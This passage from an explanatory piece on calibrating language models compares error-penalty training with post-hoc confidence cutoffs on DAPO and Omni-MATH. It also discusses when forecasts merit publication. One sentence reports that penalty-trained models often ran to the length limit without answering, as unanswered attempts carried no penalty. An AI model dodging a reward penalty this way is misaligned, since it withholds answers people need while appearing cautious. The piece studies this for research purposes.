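| DAPO, errors cost 1 point, may abstain | 33.4% | 18.2% | 21.2 |
| Omni-MATH, correctness only | 29.3% | 30.3% | 10.8 |
| Omni-MATH, errors cost 1 point | 25.0% | 19.7% | 8.3 |
| Omni-MATH, errors cost 1 point, may abstain | 20.0% | 21.0% | 8.3 |

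The models trained with penalties made fewer errors but also solved fewer problems. Many of their attempts reached the length limit before giving an answer, which carried no penalty. Adding caution after training worked better on both tests, though the differences on Omni-MATH were small and each penalised version had only one training run. With a longer limit, the order reversed on Omni-MATH, and the model trained with the 1-point penalty kept 4 percentage points more correct answers after calibration.

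The models Chen and Li tested never stated a probability. Chen and Li measured confidence from the probabilities a model assigned to the least likely tenth of the words in its answer. Their results therefore favour a separate rule for deciding when to release an answer, while the evidence for requiring stated probabilities in training comes from experiments like Damani and colleagues' comparison of RLCR with a reward for abstaining.

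Any error in the probability carries over to the release rule, but refitting the cutoff can correct for this when suitable data exist. Chen and Li set a cutoff using DAPO, but on Omni-MATH it let through every finished answer from their smaller model. As a result, 9.8% of all problems received a wrong answer, above the target of 6.5%. After they refitted the cutoff on 300 Omni-MATH problems, the figure fell to 3.7%.

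For yes/no forecasts, a cutoff on confidence is usually the wrong rule, as the grocer's case shows. The publisher should ask how well the system's past probabilities on similar questions matched events, which has little to do with how close the new forecast is to 50%. A 30% forecast from a system with a good record on floods deserves publication, while a 95% forecast about a new kind of event, from a system with no record on such events, is a better candidate for silence, or at least for a prominent warning.

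This rule doesn't cover the first pandemic or financial crisis of its kind, because there are no similar resolved questions for checking the probabilities or refitting a cutoff. The publisher has to use judgement to decide whether to release the forecast, and its entry in the private log becomes the first evidence for similar questions later.
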